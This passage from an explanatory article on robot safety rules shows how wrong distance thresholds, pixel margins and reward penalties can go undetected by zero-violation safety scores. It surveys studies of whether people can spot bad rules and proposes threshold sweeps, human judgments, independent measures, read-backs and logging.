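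If the engineers had drawn every region half as wide, the filtered arm would still have scored 0%. It would also have scored 0% with regions twice as wide, provided it started outside them. Since the score stays at zero whatever the size of the regions, the engineers can't use it to check whether that size is right.

The count may also leave out part of what people mean by carrying a cup safely. The safe set in the paper's formulas contains only gripper positions. Brunke and colleagues handle tilting separately, with a penalty that the filter weighs against following the person's command. They report that this cut the gripper's median turning speed by about 75%, but a cup that tips over slowly also spills, and a run with such a spill could still have no violations of the position limits.

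### Fifty pixels in metres

In CORE, a system by Ravichandran and colleagues, a vision-language model (VLM) writes rules from camera images. CORE has a threshold that is harder to recognise because it is in pixels rather than metres. For a hazard such as a wet floor sign, the AROUND operator widens the object's outline in the image with a kernel, a small window that the software slides over the image. The kernel is 50 pixels wide, which adds about 25 pixels on each side of the object.

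The paper gives no width in metres, but its camera settings allow a rough calculation. For an object at depth z from a camera with focal length f in pixels, the margin to each side is

margin = 25 z / f.

The system discards depth readings closer than 3 m or farther than 7 m, so z lies between those values.

| Camera | Object at 3 m | Object at 5 m | Object at 7 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot (f = 552) | 0.14 m | 0.23 m | 0.32 m |
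| Simulation, across the image (f = 274.9) | 0.27 m | 0.45 m | 0.64 m |

This arithmetic is correct if the software applies the kernel once, to an image at the resolution for which the focal lengths are valid, and if the added pixels show points at the same depth as the object.

The same rule about the same sign therefore gives the simulated robot about twice as much room as the real one. This difference can arise without anyone choosing it, because it results from using the same threshold of 50 with two different cameras.

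The margin towards the robot can be much longer, because the pixels just below the sign show floor that is closer to the camera. Suppose the real camera is level and 0.5 m above the floor, and the sign stands 5 m away. The 25 pixels below the sign's base would then cover the floor up to a point 3.4 m from the camera. This would give a robot driving straight at the sign a margin of about 1.6 m, compared with 23 cm for one passing beside it.

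The side margin may also shrink as the robot approaches. A patch of floor 25 cm to the side of the sign falls inside the widened outline only while the sign is more than 5.5 m away. CORE records its readings on a map and treats a cell as safe if at least half of the points recorded there were safe. As the robot drives from 7 m to 3 m away from the sign, CORE marks the patch unsafe for the first 1.5 m and safe for the remaining 2.5 m. The camera also records more points there as it gets closer, so the safe points will probably outnumber the unsafe ones and CORE will treat the patch as safe.

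In one of the unsafe tasks, the robot's controller tries to drive within 1 m of a working forklift. By the arithmetic above, a simulated robot driving beside the forklift could come within 0.27 to 0.64 m of it without entering the forbidden region. A test that checked for entry into that region would pass the robot, but a test that used the 1 m in the task description would fail it. The published results give success rates but not the closest distances, so readers can't work out how much room the robot left.

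Comparing CORE with the version that received the correct rules in advance doesn't reveal the problem either, because both versions turn rules into regions with the same operators. If 50 pixels is too few, both are wrong by the same amount, and their success rates can still be close.

### Other ways to get the wrong limit

Some errors come from mixed units, as in Feng and colleagues' printed formula. Most software stores metres and metres per second as plain numbers, so subtracting one from the other raises no error. A program that attached a unit to every quantity would reject the subtraction.

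Other errors come from which points the software measures between. Brunke and colleagues' filter limits the gripper's position, but a person watching the arm looks at the cup. Suppose the gripper holds an 8 cm wide cup by its centre and stops at the edge of the laptop. Unless the engineers have widened the forbidden region to allow for its width, 4 cm of the cup hangs over the keyboard, and a test that uses the gripper's position will show no violation.

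A language model may also copy a number from its prompt. Feng and colleagues include several worked examples in theirs. If one example pairs "stay away from the sofa" with 0.5 m, the model might write 0.5 m for a hospital bed or a bonfire. The result looks reasonable and comes out the same every time, so repeating the question won't expose the error. Engineers can test for copying by changing the example to 0.8 m and asking again. If the buffer for the bed also rises to 0.8 m, the number came from the example. Feng and colleagues did not run such a test.

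Even a sensible minimum distance can fail if the designer expected the robot to stay well beyond it. People who would tolerate 20 cm in a tight spot may usually carry a cup past a laptop at 45 cm. A robot that takes the shortest permitted route will pass at 20 cm on every trip. Feng and colleagues' planner looks for the shortest path outside the forbidden regions, although their filter adds some margin for distance rules. Reinforcement learning with a binary penalty can produce the same behaviour, because the robot is not penalised at 21 cm. If the robot aims for exactly 20 cm and its position errors are as likely to be inward as outward, half of its passes will be too close.

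A limit can also be so wide that the robot stops. It then commits no violations, so someone who reads only the safety score will think it has improved. Readers can see this problem in Feng and colleagues' results only because the researchers reported timeouts as well as safety. They compared their system with the method of Santos and colleagues, which marks the floor under a detected object as forbidden. In 45% of runs with areas to avoid, that method marked so much floor that the robot ran out of time, compared with 5% for their own system.

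But an engineer can't tell from a timeout alone what caused it. Feng and colleagues divide timeouts into those caused by perception and those caused by the filter, with no category for timeouts caused by a buffer that the language model set too high. In CORE's simulations, some robots stopped because noise in the depth readings created obstacles that didn't exist. An engineer who saw only a stationary robot could easily mistake this sensor problem for a wrong threshold and reduce a threshold that was correct.

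### Can people spot a bad rule by reading it?

The evidence that people can find errors in explicit rules by inspecting them is discouraging. Engineers often defend such rules by saying that a person can check them before the robot moves, and "Always keep d ≥ 0.15 m" is certainly easier to inspect than the millions of weights in a neural network.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 adults on rules written in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the distance is always at least 20 cm". The rules controlled the blue team's robots in a simple game of capture the flag. For each of 30 cases, participants saw the starting positions and judged whether every plan that followed the rule would win the game, some plan that followed it would lose, or no plan could follow it.

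Those who read the rules carefully were right 45% of the time on average. That is better than the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers, but slightly worse than approving every rule unread, which would have scored about 50% because half of the rules in the full set of cases were valid.

Participants judged valid rules correctly more often than not, but they were wrong more than half the time about rules that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they find one plan that works, instead of searching for a plan that follows the rule and fails. Someone who did this in the cup example would picture a wide, careful route past the laptop and approve the 15 cm limit because it permits that route.

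Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. They scored somewhat higher than the others, but were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants tended to prefer rules written in indented English to formulas, but were no more accurate with them.

Siu and colleagues also looked for earlier tests of the claim that such rules are easy for people to interpret. They found 25 relevant papers from 2012 to 2022. None of them had anyone other than the authors interpret the rules that the method produced.

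Later research has not solved the problem. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Siu co-wrote, compared ordinary checking, active learning without feedback, and active learning with feedback. Overall accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between the three conditions. Experience with the notation doesn't prevent misreadings either. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found misconceptions about basic operators such as "until" and "finally" among learners and researchers who used linear temporal logic, a related notation without measured quantities.

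These experiments concern the logic of a rule, which a wrong θ doesn't change. The rule for the cup is also much shorter than the ones Siu and colleagues used, which had 17 to 49 symbols. A reader would probably understand "always keep d ≥ 0.15 m" but may still miss the error, because the formula doesn't show that the user wanted 30 cm.

### Can people spot a bad reward?

Reward functions have a similar problem. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that designers check a reward against the situations they have thought of, and that the robot later meets others. A designer who tried the 15 cm limit with a half-full cup on an uncluttered desk would have seen nothing wrong. The paper proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted and act cautiously in new situations.

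The usual way to check a reward is to train a robot on it and watch the result. According to Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, this takes a lot of computing and can lead designers to fit the reward to one algorithm or one environment. They propose checking the reward directly against a person's preferences. The person ranks pairs of possible behaviours, the reward function ranks the same pairs, and the score is

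(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Comparing a reward function's rankings with people's judgments can reveal a penalty that looks severe but is too small. If a safe trip earns 10 points, a parked car earns 0 and a crash earns −50, a car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points. It therefore ranks above the parked car, although most people would rank it below.

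In a study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose a reward that trained a robot well 41% more often when they had access to the score. The study is small and used a simple simulated task, but it suggests that even specialists miss errors when they have only the reward function to examine.

For the cup, the score would be better for finding a wrong order than a wrong threshold. Suppose three paths hold the cup at 45, 25 and 12 cm for the same number of steps, and the user prefers the wider path in every pair. With a binary cost and θ = 20 cm, the 45 and 25 cm paths get equal reward and the other two pairs are ranked correctly, for a score of 2/√6, or 0.82. With θ = 30 cm, the 25 and 12 cm paths get equal reward, and the score is again 0.82. With the linear graded cost, the score is a perfect 1 at both θ = 30 cm and θ = 60 cm. A designer therefore has to test the value of θ directly.

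### Sweep the threshold

The most direct test is to run the same task with many values of θ and plot the results. The plot should include outcomes that are measured without reference to θ, such as whether the laptop gets wet and whether the cup arrives.

Suppose the robot has to carry an 8 cm wide cup through a 50 cm gap between the laptop and a wall, and always takes the permitted route that passes closest to the laptop. By the earlier estimate, if the arm drops a full cup while moving at 0.5 m/s, the spill can reach a laptop up to 32 cm away.

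| θ | Steps inside θ | Could a drop wet the laptop? | Can the cup get through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0 | yes | yes |
| 20 cm | 0 | yes | yes |
| 30 cm | 0 | yes | yes |
| 35 cm | 0 | no | yes |
| 40 cm | 0 | no | yes |
| 45 cm | 0 | no | no |

The usual safety score is zero in every row. The other two columns change at about 32 and 42 cm, so θ should lie between those values for this cup and gap. If no θ gives an acceptable result in both columns, the robot needs a lid, a slower arm or another route.

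A sweep also shows whether a small change in θ would change a conclusion. For example, lowering the limit from 0.20 to 0.15 m reversed the ranking of two paths. Engineers can also start from recorded demonstrations. *Video2STL* (2026) describes a form of signal temporal logic that leaves the constants in a rule open, so software can search for the values that fit the data. However, demonstrations alone give only an upper limit on θ.

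Sweeping θ is easy for a safety filter in simulation, because the engineer only changes a number and runs the task again. A trained policy must be retrained for each value, so testing six values with three training runs each takes 18 runs. Scoring old recordings with a new θ takes almost no computation, but it doesn't show how a robot trained with that θ would have moved. Errors in the simulator also affect the sweep. If real coffee splashes farther than simulated coffee, the θ chosen from the plot will be too small.

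### Ask people about the close cases

A sweep finds the distances at which the physical results change, but not the distances that people would call "away from". To find those, the engineer can place the cup at eight distances, most of them close to the current θ, show each arrangement to 20 people in random order and ask whether it follows the rule. At 10 seconds per answer, the 160 judgements take less than half an hour of people's time. A real desk is better than photographs, which would be quicker to show but may cause people to misjudge distances.

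Twenty people are enough to find a gross error but not to set an exact limit. If five of them call 20 cm too close, the share in the wider population could be from about 9% to 49%. If 25 out of 100 do, the range narrows to about 17% to 35%. The answers also apply only to the cup, the desk and the people in the test. If the hazard requires more distance than people ask for, the engineer should use the larger distance.

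### Score with something the robot didn't use

A test can reveal a wrong threshold only if it measures something besides that threshold. In a simulated driving experiment in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), fourteen robotics experts designed rewards, and the researchers judged the resulting behaviour by seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. The researchers kept these violations out of the features available for the reward, so that a car couldn't do well merely by satisfying the reward it was given.

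For the cup, an overhead camera that the filter doesn't use could measure the smallest gap between the edges of the cup and the laptop on each trip. Publishing every gap is more useful than publishing the share that passed, because a reader who thinks the right limit is 30 cm can then recount the violations. Similarly, for CORE, a list of the closest distances to the forklift would show how much room the robot left.

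The engineer can also replace the laptop with a sheet of paper of the same size and fill the cup with coloured water. Making the gripper release the cup at the point closest to the paper gives a result on every trip. Waiting for accidental spills would take too long, since even 100 dry trips are compatible with a spill rate of 3%. Twenty drops at each of six values of θ would make 120 drops, a day's work for one person.

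An outside measure has its own definitions, which may also be wrong. The paper test doesn't detect steam, and an overhead camera doesn't show how high the arm lifts the cup. The measure also loses its independence if engineers keep adjusting the robot until it passes.

Using two different kinds of check helps find wrong thresholds. *AuXSpec* (2026), which concerns specifications for ordinary computer programs, compared errors people found by review with errors found during mathematical proof. Of 14 problems with errors in the specification, only three were caught by both methods. A team relying on either method alone would have missed some of the others.

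### Read the number back

The person who gave the rule can often correct the number if the robot tells them what it is. After the instruction about the cup, the robot could reply that it will keep at least 15 cm between the edges of the cup and the laptop. This takes a few seconds and would expose many errors of unit or scale, such as 1.5 cm or 15 m.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) takes a similar approach to rules about the order of events. It has a language model explain which part of the original requirement each part of the formula expresses, and it discusses software that draws the rule as a timeline. This is meant to let people who don't know the notation check whether the formula means what they wanted.

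Given the results of Siu and colleagues, a robot shouldn't simply ask "Is that all right?", because many people will say yes. They suggest showing people several rules and asking which is valid, or showing examples of the behaviour that a rule produces. Here the robot could hold an empty cup at 15, 25 and 40 cm, in random order, and ask which positions are too close. Siu and colleagues didn't test these suggestions, so it is unclear how much they would help.

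Reading back every rule would soon annoy people. Feng and colleagues limit the number of questions by having their model request clarification when an instruction is ambiguous or conflicts with another. However, this would not catch a wrong distance that the model writes with high confidence. It would be safer to require a read-back whenever a limit is new, unusually small or applies close to someone's body.

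A second language model can help decide which rules a person should check. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) compared models' judgments of whether a generated specification contained an error with the majority vote of three people. It concluded that models can flag likely errors for human review but aren't reliable enough to make the final decision. The errors in those specifications included wrong lower bounds and confusion over whether a number was a change or a final value. A robot moving at 1 m/s could make the second mistake if told to "slow down by 0.3 m/s", slowing to 0.3 m/s instead of 0.7 m/s.

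### Log the number with its reason

An engineer who finds "0.35" in a file two years later can't judge it without knowing where it came from. A useful log entry for the cup would contain:

- the user's words, "keep the cup away from the laptop"
- the quantity, which is the smallest gap between the edges of the cup and the laptop, in metres
- the threshold, 0.35
- the source, such as an engineer's name, or the model's version and its full prompt
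- the reason, which is that a full cup dropped at 0.5 m/s can wet a surface 32 cm away
- the conditions, which are an open cup of up to 250 ml on a flat desk
- the date and the tests that someone ran with this value.

Recording the quantity and its unit would expose any confusion between metres and metres per second, or between distances measured from centres and from edges. Recording the prompt would show whether the number matches one of its examples. For CORE's AROUND operator, the engineer would have to write "50 pixels" where the entry requires metres, and would probably notice that the margin depends on the camera.

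CORE already records a reason for the VLM's choice of regions. In one hospital run, the VLM missed the wet floor sign and wrote that "AROUND is not needed as there are no hazards or social entities". Anyone who compared that reason with the image could see the mistake. The recorded reason can't help anyone check the width of the margin, because the VLM didn't choose that width.

A person needs a few minutes per rule to keep such a log. A robot that updates its rules every few seconds would produce thousands of entries a day, so someone would have to read a sample, along with the entries from any run that ended badly. A language model can also write a convincing reason for a bad number, so a reason such as "standard safe distance for electronics" should count as missing until someone finds the standard.
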